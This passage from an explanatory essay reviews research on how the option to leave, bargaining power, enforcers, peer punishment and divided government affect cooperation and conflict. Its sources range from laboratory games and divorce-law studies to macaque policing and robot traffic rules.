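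Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, added a version in which either student could insist on playing, so a pair avoided a round only if both wanted to. They compared it with Hauk's earlier data. Each version had 21 players, and these are the shares of all possible choices:

| | Cooperated | Defected | Did not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone had to play** | 36% | 64% | – |
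| **Either student could refuse** | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| **Only both together could refuse** | 38% | 26% | 36% |

Exit helped if the aim was to reduce defection, but not if it was to increase the total amount of cooperation. When either student could refuse to play, a little over half the choices in the games that took place were cooperative, compared with 36 per cent when everyone had to play. But more than half the possible games did not take place, so there was less cooperation in total. Defection fell much further, from 64 to 20 per cent of all possible choices.

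The option to refuse may have stopped some pairs from learning to cooperate, because students who had to keep playing with a defector had more chances to win that person over. Hauk counted a relationship as cooperative if both students cooperated for at least four rounds in a row. In the first game, 19 per cent of all possible pairs did this when they could refuse, compared with 6 per cent when they had to play. By the tenth game, the figures were 32 per cent when they could refuse and 56 per cent when they had to play.

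The version in which one student could insist on playing seems a good compromise, because it produced as much cooperation as compulsory play and far less defection. A student who wanted to cooperate could keep a reluctant partner in the game and show good intentions. But outside the laboratory, a right to keep someone in a relationship would also help people who want to exploit that person.

Hauk and Nagel also observed students who had tried to avoid a game but whose partner made them play. These students defected 81 per cent of the time, while students who had chosen to play defected 24 per cent of the time. This suggests that people who opt out are often would-be defectors. But some may have wanted to leave because they expected their partner to defect, and then defected to protect themselves.

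Exit was worth more than mutual defection in all these comparisons. Hauk also tried a version in which mutual defection paid 1 and exit still paid 0, so refusing to play a defector paid less than defecting in return. Average cooperation in that version ranged from 5 to 36 per cent across the ten games, compared with 22 to 45 per cent when everyone had to play and mutual defection cost 1. The two versions differed in their payoffs as well as in exit, so the comparison does not show that exit reduced cooperation. A third of the students refused to play at the start of a game, at a cost to themselves, to signal that they would not put up with defection, and in one group nearly all the cooperation began this way.

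Hauk's students could refuse a game but could not replace a partner with a stranger. The experiments therefore show how exit protects people from cheats, but not how it helps cheats find new victims. Exit also generally helped in other experiments. Izquierdo and colleagues list a 1999 study by Thomas Boone and Michael Macy among those in which an exit option promoted cooperation. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016), by Bo-Yu Zhang and colleagues, found that cooperation and defection could both persist when people could leave defectors, much as in the simulations.

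### More cooperation or less conflict

Most of this research measures cooperation, but less cooperation doesn't always mean more conflict, since two people who never meet neither cooperate nor fight. In Hauk's experiment, giving either student the right to refuse reduced both cooperation and defection. That result would satisfy someone who wanted fewer people to be hurt, but not someone who wanted more joint work.

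Defection need not be conflict either. In the simulations by Graser and colleagues, a player who defects withholds a benefit but doesn't damage what the partner already has. A contractor who does poor work is defecting in this sense, but one who breaks the customer's windows to force payment is fighting. The simulations are therefore good evidence that exit can help people do business together, but much weaker evidence that it prevents fights. Hauk's experiment is more informative about conflict, because two students who both defected lost money and could have avoided the loss by staying apart.

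Leaving can also start a fight. In the models, players part without quarrelling over shared property, and nobody tries to stop a partner from going. But business partners who separate may have to divide a company, and each may sue for a larger share. Exit reduces conflict only if it ends more harm than it causes.

Sorting also shifts the remaining harm onto people looking for partners. In the earlier example, someone who needs a new partner has a one-half chance of meeting a defector in the first round and a four-fifths chance in the fourth. Most cooperators are safer by then, but a cooperator who has just arrived, or whose partner has died, faces worse odds than anyone did at the start.

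### What makes leaving work

The threat to leave works only if the partners expect to keep dealing with each other. The students in Hauk's experiment knew that each game would end after ten rounds. When they could refuse to play, cooperation in the games they played rose to 72 per cent of choices in the sixth round, then fell to 29 per cent in the tenth. Similarly, a firm that is about to close can cheat its suppliers more safely than one that plans to order from them again, because it has little to lose if they stop dealing with it.

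Searching for a new partner also has to lower a player's payoff, but not by too much. Suppose *d* is 0.8, people cooperate from the first round, and each search lowers the searcher's payoff by *k*. A cheat gains 2 and then loses 0.8*k*, so cheating brings no net gain if *k* is at least 2.5. A victim whose partner will always defect can stay and get 1 a round, or search for someone who will cooperate and get 3. The improvement is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, so the victim should leave if *k* is below 10. Any *k* between 2.5 and 10 deters cheating without trapping the victim. If *k* is higher, victims have to rely on retaliation, as they would if they couldn't leave.

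Difficulty finding a new partner tends to hurt defectors more than cooperators, because defectors change partners more often. Izquierdo and colleagues found that adding delays to the search for a partner did not reduce cooperation in their model. A landlord who loses a month's rent whenever a tenant leaves has much more reason to treat tenants well than one with a queue of applicants.

Information about newcomers can sustain cooperation even when it is easy to find a new partner. Suppose again that *d* is 0.8, but players lose nothing by searching and a cheat has some chance of getting a permanent bad record. Anyone with such a record gets 1 a round from then on instead of 3, a loss worth 8. A player therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of a bad record is at least one in four. If cheats always got a bad record, cooperation would require *d* to be at least 0.5, the same as for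 locked-in partners.

Records of past behaviour are more useful when people can use them to choose their partners. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015), simulated individuals could see how often others had helped. Cooperation averaged 52 per cent when the simulation assigned partners at random, and 96 per cent when individuals could choose them. But a false record could shut an honest person out of every future partnership.

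Finally, for the option to leave to help, better partners must be available. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2021), Chen Shen and colleagues let simulated players leave the game for a small, certain payoff instead of cooperating or defecting. This option helped cooperation flourish in a population where anyone could meet anyone, once players interacted repeatedly or had reputations. It helped less on networks, where players dealt only with their neighbours.

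On the networks, players who left the game took a certain payoff and were protected from bad neighbours, but did not get better ones. Cooperators, defectors and players who left often replaced one another in a cycle. Defectors exploited cooperators and spread. Players who left then did better than defectors surrounded by other defectors, and cooperators in turn did better than players who left. With some networks and exit payoffs, the cycle swung so widely that the players who left died out and defectors took over.

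In an experiment with 785 people, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis (2011) found that cooperation declined when participants could rarely or never change whom they were connected to, but persisted when they could do so often. Before making or breaking a connection, participants learned whether the other person had cooperated in the previous round, so the result reflects this information as well as the option to leave.

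Partners may also differ in how easily they can replace each other. A town's only large employer can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can find another job nearby. The worker's threat to leave then does little to restrain the employer, who can extract concessions by threatening to fire the worker.

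## Exit as bargaining power

A worker with a good offer from another employer may get a pay rise without resigning, because the employer only has to believe the worker would leave. The ability to leave can improve how people treat each other even when nobody leaves, but many threats to leave have no effect.

### When an offer elsewhere matters

An outside option is what an agent gets if it leaves instead of reaching agreement. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B could get 30 elsewhere. Economists often used a method called splitting the difference, which treats B as sure of 30 and shares the remaining 70 equally, so B gets 65. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) helped to correct this method in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by modelling bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers.

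A and B take turns to make offers. If each refusal delays the deal and reduces its value to both sides by 10 per cent, whoever goes first asks for 52.6 and offers 47.4. The other side could refuse and ask for 52.6 in its turn, but after the delay that would be worth only 47.4, so it accepts. As the time between offers shrinks, the shares approach 50 each.

If B's outside option is worth 30, B can threaten to leave unless it gets 65. But if A refuses, B would stay, because staying gets it about 50 and leaving gets it only 30. A knows this, so B gets 50. If the outside option is worth 60, B would leave rather than take 50, so A has to offer 60. A doesn't have to offer more, because B has no better option.

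| B's outside option | B's share if they split the difference | B's share if B leaves only when leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The last column follows the outside option principle. An outside option affects the bargain only if it is worth more than its holder would otherwise get by staying, in which case the holder gets exactly what the option is worth.

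*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains how much this depends on the details of the bargaining. The result assumes that both sides know what the option is worth and bargain face to face, so anyone who wants to leave has to hear one more offer first. If people can instead hang up as soon as the other side refuses an offer, "take it or leave it" may work even when the threat behind it looks weak. The result also assumes that B must abandon the talks to take the option. If B could earn the equivalent of 30 from temporary work while the dispute dragged on, splitting the difference would be correct and B would get 65.

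Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two methods on people bargaining, and the principle predicted their deals better than splitting the difference did. Later experiments gave it weaker support. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and that pairs often wasted part of the money. Behaviour shifted in the direction the theory predicted, but its specific predictions were mostly wrong.

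A valuable exit option can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1995), by Binmore, Proulx and colleagues, one player claimed a share of a prize while the other either claimed a share too or took a fixed payment, which left the first player with nothing. The second player usually stayed when the payment was small but often left when it was large, although staying could have made both better off. The researchers attribute this to people learning to demand a large share faster than they learn to leave enough for the other side.

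Evidence from wages fits the principle better. Simon Jäger and colleagues reported in 2020 that large increases in Austrian unemployment benefits hardly affected wages. That makes sense if most workers still preferred their jobs to unemployment, because a threat to quit and live on benefits would not have been credible.

Theorists have found that the outside option principle needs more assumptions than it seemed to. Suppose a seller can deal with a buyer who values a painting at 100 or one who values it at 60. The principle predicts a price of 60. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) proves that very patient, rational players could settle on any price from 50 to 100, unless further assumptions rule out behaviour such as approaching a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* describes equilibria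 in which the only player with an outside option gets much less than it would without one. The principle is therefore better for identifying empty threats than for predicting the exact terms of a deal.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a customer of a declining firm can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on managers if lost customers cost them money, and complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. But the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave and the best at complaining, so their exit can weaken voice.

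Suppose a head teacher will replace a bad teacher if 20 parents complain, and 25 are ready to do so. If 10 of them can afford a private school and move their children, only 15 remain and the teacher stays. The departures would still help if the school lost enough money to worry the head. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly despite competition from lorries. Its most demanding customers had switched to lorries, and public money covered the losses.

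Albert Hirschman had thought that exit and voice mainly worked against each other, and East Germany seemed to fit this view. More than two million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it later got rid of critics by expelling them or letting West Germany pay for their release. In the autumn of 1989, however, exit and voice increased together. Tens of thousands of people escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia while huge crowds demonstrated at home. Some chanted that they wanted to leave, and others replied that they were staying.

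Hirschman revised his view in a 1993 essay on these events. He argued that when people leave quietly, their complaints leave with them, but when they leave in a visible mass, those who remain learn that others are unhappy too and that the government is weak. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found in 2003 that protest in East German counties rose with emigration up to a point and then declined, presumably because too many potential protesters had gone. If that is right, Hirschman's earlier and later views were both partly correct.

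### Divorce without consent

Marriage law offers a better test of whether exit reduces actual violence. In most American states before the 1970s, a spouse who wanted a divorce had to prove that the other was at fault or get the other's consent. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Going alone together*, call an exit that both sides have to approve a joint outside option. Many states later introduced unilateral divorce, which lets either spouse end the marriage.

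Suppose a marriage is worth 40 to the wife and 60 to the husband, and a divorce would give her 55 and him 30. If divorce requires his consent, he can refuse and change nothing. If the law lets her leave without it, he has to treat her well enough to make staying worth 55 to her. That leaves him 45, which is still more than he would get from a divorce, so he agrees and her life improves although they remain married. The law would make no difference to a wife who already got 60 from her marriage, so any benefit should go mainly to people in the worst marriages.

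Some theories of the family predict no such change, because a couple who quarrel over chores may threaten each other with a week of silence or a night on the sofa rather than divorce. Divorce law affects neither threat.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, compared 36 states and Washington, DC, which introduced unilateral divorce at different times, with 14 states whose law did not change between 1964 and 1996. Female suicide fell by an average of 8 to 10 per cent over the 20 years after a reform, relative to the other states. Most of the decline was among women aged 25 to 65, and there was no clear change among men.

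They measured domestic violence with national surveys from 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they settled conflicts. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent during the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference of about 4 points is roughly a third of the average rate of 11.7 per cent. Severe violence by wives also fell.

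The surveys included only couples who lived together, so violence may have fallen because violent couples separated. Stevenson and Wolfers doubt that this explains the whole decline. The reforms reduced the married population by only about 1 to 2 per cent over ten years, so even if all the lost marriages had been violent, they would account for less than half the decline. That argument relies on earlier estimates of how the laws affected divorce, which *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates* found to be "extremely fragile". A more basic weakness is that 31 states had already changed their laws by 1976, so the first survey came too late to measure violence in those states before the reforms.

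They also estimated that about 10 per cent fewer women were killed by their husbands, but warned that this decline may have begun before the reforms.

Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022), in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, reproduced these results almost exactly and then questioned the method, which partly compares states that have just changed their law with states that changed it earlier. If a reform takes years to have its full effect, the earlier states are still changing and make a poor comparison group. When the researchers left out these comparisons, female suicide still fell by 15 per cent. After they adjusted for differences such as income and employment, the fall was 7 per cent and no longer statistically significant.

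They also found no significant effect on homicide. Their conclusion that the laws had not benefited women on balance goes too far. They estimated that killings of wives by husbands fell by 5 per cent, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 36 per cent to a rise of about 27 per cent. They did not apply the newer methods to the domestic violence data, so the original finding on violence still rests on two surveys and a small group of comparison states.

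Results from other countries conflict. Pablo Brassiolo found in 2016 that violence between spouses fell by roughly 30 per cent after Spain made divorce easier in 2005. Aixa García-Ramos found in 2021 that unilateral divorce increased violence against women in Mexico. One possible reason is that some men use violence to take away a wife's new bargaining power. In the United States, Ciacci, Martín Rodrigo and colleagues found in *Unilateral divorce laws affect women's welfare* (2023) that unilateral divorce reduced women's housework time and increased their leisure, which is evidence of a shift in power.

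### The danger of leaving

A right to leave may protect people on average and still endanger those who use it. Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared 220 women killed by their partners in American cities with 343 living abused women. Women who had separated from a highly controlling partner after living together faced about nine times the risk of being killed. The comparison can't prove that separation caused the killings, because women may be more likely to leave men who are already becoming more dangerous. But the risk is large enough that anyone helping a victim leave should plan for it.

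Violence of this kind can also keep people from leaving. In the earlier example, the wife would get 55 from a divorce. If she expects her husband to respond with violence that would reduce this by 20, leaving is worth only 35 to her, less than the 40 she gets now. She can still legally leave, but her threat to do so is again not credible. A refuge or a protection order that cut the expected harm to 5 would raise the value of leaving to 50 and force him to treat her better.

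### People with nowhere to go

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970 that the first states arose where defeated people could not escape. In the Amazon basin, a village that lost a war could move and clear new land. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so once the good land was taken, the losers had to stay and pay tribute. Carneiro called such places circumscribed, and thought that states had arisen the same way in the Nile valley and Mesopotamia.

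If a village produces 100 a year and its people could make 80 by moving, a conqueror who takes more than 20 will lose them. If moving would leave them with only 10, the conqueror can take up to 90. Rulers therefore gain more from conquest, and have more reason to start wars, when their subjects have worse alternatives.

Critics pointed to states, such as those of the lowland Maya, that developed without obvious barriers to leaving. Carneiro allowed that hostile neighbours could trap people as effectively as a desert, and that unusually rich land might keep them from moving. These additions make the theory fit more cases but harder to test, because most farming peoples have neighbours.

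Recent work supports other explanations of how states began at least as well as Carneiro's. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) argued that hierarchies developed where people grew cereals, which rulers can easily seize and store, rather than wherever the land was most productive. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring (2023) found that states in ancient Iraq tended to form where a river had moved away and farmers needed canals. Those farmers may have accepted a government because it was useful to them. Carneiro's idea still plausibly explains why subjects put up with harsh rulers, but it is less convincing as a general account of where states came from.

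### Leaving something jointly owned

Workers can leave a factory without having to divide it with the owner, but when two partners who own a restaurant separate, they have to decide who keeps it, and each has reason to mislead the other about what it is worth to them.

Many partnership contracts let one partner name a price for a half share and then require the other to buy or sell at that price. Suppose A and B each own half of a restaurant that is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. If A knows B's valuation, A can name a price of 31. B sells, because half the restaurant is worth only 30 to B, and A pays 31 for a share worth 50 to A. If A named a price below 30, B would buy A's half instead.

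The rule works less well when A has to guess B's value. Suppose B's value for the whole restaurant is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If A names a price *p* for the whole, and so *p*/2 for each half, B sells with probability *p*/100. A's best price is 25 plus half of A's own value. If the restaurant is worth 100 to A, A's best price is 75. If it is worth 80 to B, B will then buy, even though A values it more.

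If A's value is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, the restaurant goes to the partner who values it less one time in eight. This happens mostly when the two values are close, so the average loss is only about 1, compared with an average value of 67 if the restaurant always went to the partner who values it more. A bigger problem is that neither partner may want to name the price. A partner who values the restaurant at 50 can expect 25 from naming the price but about 31 from choosing whether to buy or sell.

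Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that equal partners can avoid even this small loss. Each could secretly bid for the whole restaurant, and the higher bidder would buy the other's half at a price based on the average of the two bids. Because neither knows whether they will buy or sell, each risks overpaying if they bid too high and selling too cheaply if they bid too low. Both adjust their bids in the same way, so the partner who values the restaurant more always wins.

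This balance disappears when one partner owns nearly everything. A partner with 95 per cent is mainly a seller and gains by overstating the place's value, while the partner with 5 per cent is mainly a buyer and gains by understating it. Some worthwhile sales will then fail. Cramton and colleagues proved that if ownership is too unequal, no voluntary procedure can guarantee the right result without outside money. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the example, each partner must own at least about 21 per cent for such a guarantee to be possible.

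Their proof assumes that each partner knows what the restaurant is worth to them, and that both can pay. If only A has seen a letter from the landlord ending the lease, B may buy a restaurant that is about to close. If B values half the restaurant at 40 but can borrow only 20, A can name a price of 21 and force B to sell. The richer partner can therefore use an apparently even-handed rule to push the other out.

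### What makes the threat empty

Leaving can also become more costly for one side than the other after a relationship begins. Suppose a supplier could earn 60 elsewhere, but only 10 once it buys machines that make parts for a single carmaker. After the purchase, the carmaker can demand a lower price. A supplier that expects this may refuse to buy the machines.

But easier exit also discourages some investments. Betsey Stevenson found in 2007 that newly married couples in states with unilateral divorce were less likely to support each other through school. A husband who pays for his wife's degree gets little in return if she leaves when she graduates.

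People can try to keep a good alternative ready, but their partners may resent it. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option before bargaining with a buyer. Their results broadly supported the idea that buyers treat a seller less generously when the investment looks opportunistic. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a different problem, which arises when the seller doesn't know how much the buyer can afford. A buyer who can't afford much may show this by waiting before answering an offer. If the seller might give up and sell elsewhere, waiting becomes risky, and the seller can end up worse off for having the option.

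One side may also hold something the other would lose by leaving, such as an immigrant worker's passport. If a new job is worth 60 to the worker and the passport is worth 40, leaving without it is worth only 20, so an employer who pays 50 need not worry that the worker will leave. Such hostages can prevent conflict when each side holds one, because both then lose by breaking the relationship, but a hostage held by only one side mostly helps that side exploit the other.

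Some things lose most of their value when their owners divide them. A restaurant worth 100 might bring only 40 if its two partners closed it and sold the ovens and tables, leaving each with 20. A partner who now gets 30 would lose by closing it, so the other can keep 70 with little fear that they will leave. A contract that let the weaker partner demand a buyout would make the threat to leave believable, if a court would enforce it.

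## Institutions that punish, police and divide power

A right to demand a buyout depends on an enforcer, a third party that can punish agents or block their actions, such as a court, a police force or a regulator. Unlike a mediator, an enforcer can change what agents gain by cheating. Enforcers are therefore useful to agents who can neither separate nor leave, but an enforcer strong enough to punish cheats can also rob honest agents.

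### How large a fine has to be

With the usual payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other player defects. Suppose an enforcer catches defectors with probability *q* and fines them *F*. The expected fine for defecting is then *qF*, and if this is more than 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. An enforcer who catches half of all defectors needs a fine above 4, and one who catches a tenth needs a fine above 20.

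A fine too small to deter defection against a cooperator can still change the game. If *qF* is 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5, more than the 3 from cooperating, but defecting against a defector yields −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Each player is therefore better off doing the opposite of what the other does, as in the hawk-dove game.

If the enforcer also mistakenly fines cooperators, with probability *e*, the fine has to be larger. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so (*q* − *e*)*F* must be more than 2. If the enforcer fines half of all defectors and a fifth of all cooperators, the fine must rise from 4 to about 6.7. A cooperator then loses 1.3 a round to mistaken fines and keeps 1.7, which is still better than the 1 from mutual defection. If the enforcer fined three cooperators in ten, the fine would have to be 10 and a cooperator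 would keep nothing. With these payoffs, an enforcer who fines the innocent more than half as often as the guilty leaves everyone worse off than having no enforcer, unless the players get the money back.

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains each player 2 a round, so even a perfect enforcer would not be worth hiring if its wages cost each player more than that.

### Punishment by peers

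Players can avoid paying an enforcer by punishing each other. But the punisher usually has to give something up, while everyone benefits if the offender reforms, so each player would rather leave the job to somebody else. If all the players cared only about their own earnings and knew when the game would end, nobody would punish or cooperate.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose such a system. Their 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Each person then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their community's common pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. Everyone then received 20 more tokens, which people in the community with sanctions could spend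 on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

If all 12 people are in one community and the other 11 contribute everything, someone who contributes nothing gains about 17 tokens. Spending six tokens on punishment removes that gain. That is about half a token each if the other 11 share it, but a lot for one person to spend alone.

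| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of people in the first round** | 37% | 63% |
| **Share of people in the last round** | 93% | 7% |
| **Average contribution in the last round** | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| **Average earnings in the last round** | 51.4 | 41.9 |

In the first few rounds, members of the community with sanctions earned about 6 fewer tokens per round than members of the other community, partly because each token used to punish destroyed four tokens in all. Such punishment is itself a small conflict, and it is worthwhile only if it soon becomes rare.

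In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set beforehand. In Oxford only 64 per cent of people ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the others. About a fifth of high contributors punished low contributors, much as in the original, so a minority willing to punish seems to be enough.

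The result is robust, but the design made punishing unusually safe. The computer shuffled the list of players every round so that nobody could recognise anyone from earlier rounds, and a punished player could not retaliate before the round ended. The experiment also allowed rewards, so punishment may not explain the whole result.

### When the punished strike back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let punished players retaliate. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did when nobody could punish.

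An earlier version, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gives details of the sessions in which the computer formed new groups of four every round. Participants punished someone on 136 of 1,080 possible occasions, and the victims retaliated a quarter of the time. Just over half of those who retaliated inflicted exactly as much punishment as they had received, and 13 per cent inflicted more. The motive was probably revenge, because players' identifying numbers changed every round and nobody could gain a reputation for retaliating.

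By the last round, average contributions in these sessions were between about 1 and 4.5 units out of 20. In a comparison session without retaliation, they were above 9. There was only one such session, but other researchers had found similarly high contributions when punishers were safe from retaliation.

A modest risk of revenge can discourage punishers because they have little to gain from punishing. In Gürerk's experiment, a punisher paid 1 unit to make another player lose 3. If one victim in four retaliated in the same way, the punisher's expected cost would rise to 1.75 units.

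Cooperation can survive retaliation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (2016), 192 students in Valencia played in fixed groups of four and could always tell who had done what. In some groups, players could attach a message to a punishment, stating how much people should contribute and why. In others, anyone who retaliated had to write to the person they were punishing. Each measure raised contributions and earnings compared with groups that could not communicate, but combining them had no added benefit. Explanations may have made punishment look like the enforcement of a rule instead of a personal attack, or communication alone may have been enough to raise cooperation, as it is in most social dilemma experiments.

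Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, found that sanctions had only modest effects where retaliation was possible, whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that some people also punish those who contribute most, and that this was common in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, and rare in others. Since peers may punish the wrong people and start feuds, many societies give the job of punishing to someone else.

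### Removing the police

Retaliation is less of a problem for an enforcer whom others are afraid to attack. Pigtailed macaques acknowledge another monkey's power by silently baring their teeth at it. In a captive group of 84 at a research centre in Georgia, a few monkeys received far more of these signals than the rest, and they also broke up the most fights. Three adult males and the highest-ranking female averaged 34.5 effective interventions each, compared with 5.8 for the other adults and near-adults. They often intervened without taking sides, and sometimes stopped a fight just by walking towards it.

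In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) tested what this policing did for the group by moving the three males indoors for ten hours on randomly chosen days over 20 weeks. On those days, the remaining monkeys fought more often and more fiercely, and more of them joined in others' fights. Opponents made up after 17 per cent of fights, compared with 25 per cent when the males were present. The group also groomed and played less. None of the other monkeys took over the policing.

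The males had effectively intervened in fewer than a fifth of all fights, so the fights they would have stopped probably don't explain the whole increase. Their presence also seems to have discouraged monkeys from starting fights and made it safer to approach others. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) tested this by mapping who groomed and played with whom on days with and without the males, leaving out the males' own connections. When the males were away, the remaining monkeys had significantly fewer grooming and play partners and mixed less with monkeys outside their usual circle.

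Two facts count against the alternative explanation that the others were fighting over the vacant top positions. Low-ranking monkeys attacked their superiors less often when the males were away, and the males stayed within sight and hearing of the group during their temporary removal.

A weakness that is harder to fix is that the researchers removed three of the group's four adult males. The same problems did not follow when a low-ranking female left because of illness, but she differed from the males in sex, size and rank as well as in policing. A better comparison would remove powerful males that did not police, if such males existed. The study also covered only one captive group, whose members could not leave, and it couldn't show whether other members would have started policing after a few months.

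Policing doesn't require much intelligence, since some genes suppress others that spread at the expense of the organism. But it depends on large differences in power. The macaques that policed could do so with little risk or effort because the rest of the group had already conceded that they would win a fight.

### Rules agreed in advance

Agents need less policing if they follow rules that keep them out of each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied such rules for robots that share a building but have different programmers. Without such rules, one person could program all the robots together, but would have to redo much of the work whenever someone added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate each time they met, or ask a central controller for instructions, much as some AI agents now take orders from a team lead. But many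 robots might have to negotiate at every step, or might overwhelm the controller.

A social law is a restriction that every programmer accepts in advance. If all robots keep to the right of a path, no two will meet head-on, and they don't have to exchange messages. Each programmer gives up some routes, but can plan the rest knowing how other robots will behave.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out laws for robots on a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. In each unit of time a robot can move to a neighbouring point or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point.

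Their simplest law works even for robots that can't see. Every robot must keep moving along the same fixed loop, which passes through every point on the grid. Because all the robots advance one step at a time in the same direction, the gaps between them never change and they never collide. But a robot on a 10 by 10 grid may have to take 99 steps to reach the point just behind it.

A more flexible law requires robots that can detect others one point away. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions:

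1. A robot travels along these streets towards its destination and may turn only a few times.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. To reach a point between the streets, a robot enters the block at a fixed corner and follows a strict pattern of moves and waits, so that robots already inside stay ahead of new arrivals.

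On an *n* by *n* grid with relatively few robots, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps under this law. If *n* is 1,000, a 1,000-step journey takes at most about 3,000 steps, while the single loop could require nearly a million. A robot spends most of the delay waiting with its motor off, so long journeys use hardly any extra energy.

These proofs are about an idealised grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz also showed that designing a useful law for an arbitrary system is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. Designers do this work only once, though, whereas negotiation takes effort at every meeting.

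Their guarantee also depends on every robot obeying. Some laws are in a robot's own interest to obey. A robot that drives on the left while everyone else keeps right will crash, so it does best to keep right, much as intruders do best to yield when owners always fight. But if the others brake to avoid a crash, a robot that ignores the priority rule and pushes in at junctions will save time at their expense. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that obeying some laws may be irrational when agents have different designers. Such laws need a fine or a barrier, which brings back the need for an enforcer.

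### Who restrains the enforcer

In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), the economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini concluded that dividing a government's power between an executive and a legislature helps protect voters only if the two branches have conflicting interests and neither can act without the other's consent. Dividing power in any other way can make matters worse.

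In a simplified example, a government collects 100 a year, and its ruler can either take it all at once and lose the next election or take less each year and stay in office. If the ruler values next year's income at 0.8 times this year's, 20 a year for ever is worth 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100. Voters therefore have to let the ruler keep 20 a year.

Now suppose that two branches can each take money without the other's approval. If each normally takes *r*, either could grab the 100 − *r* that the other leaves. Continuing to take only *r* is worth *r*/0.2, which must be at least 100 − *r* to prevent this. So *r* has to be at least 16.7, and voters lose at least 33 a year in total. Like two departments that share a budget, each branch has a reason to take the money before the other does.

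Requiring both branches to consent can reverse this. Suppose only one branch handles the money, and voters would dismiss both if the money were stolen. The other branch would gain nothing from the theft and would lose its office, so it refuses to consent. Voters then need to leave the politicians very little. But if the branch that handles the money can offer the other a share, the two will give up looting only when their offices are worth a combined 100.

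| Who can take the money | Yearly cost to voters |
|---|---|
| **One ruler** | 20 |
| **Two branches, each acting alone** | 33 |
| **Two branches that must both consent and can't share the loot** | Close to 0 |
| **Two branches that must both consent but can share the loot** | 20 |

The example assumes that voters notice a theft and act together to punish it. The political scientist Barry Weingast examined that assumption in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can survive if one of two groups of citizens resists, but not if both do.

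Suppose the ruler takes 3 from each group. Resisting costs each group 1, and if both resist they keep their money. A group that resists alone loses 4, so each group will resist only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will too. Citizens who all hate the ruler may stay quiet because they doubt that the others will resist.

A ruler who robs only one group is even safer, since the other group would lose 1 by helping and gain nothing immediately. It may still help if it expects the same protection in return. If the ruler would otherwise rob it one year in three, it would lose an average of 1 a year, and avoiding that is worth 4 to a group with a *d* of 0.8. Losing 1 to help once is then worthwhile, and if the ruler expects the groups to unite, neither has to bear that loss.

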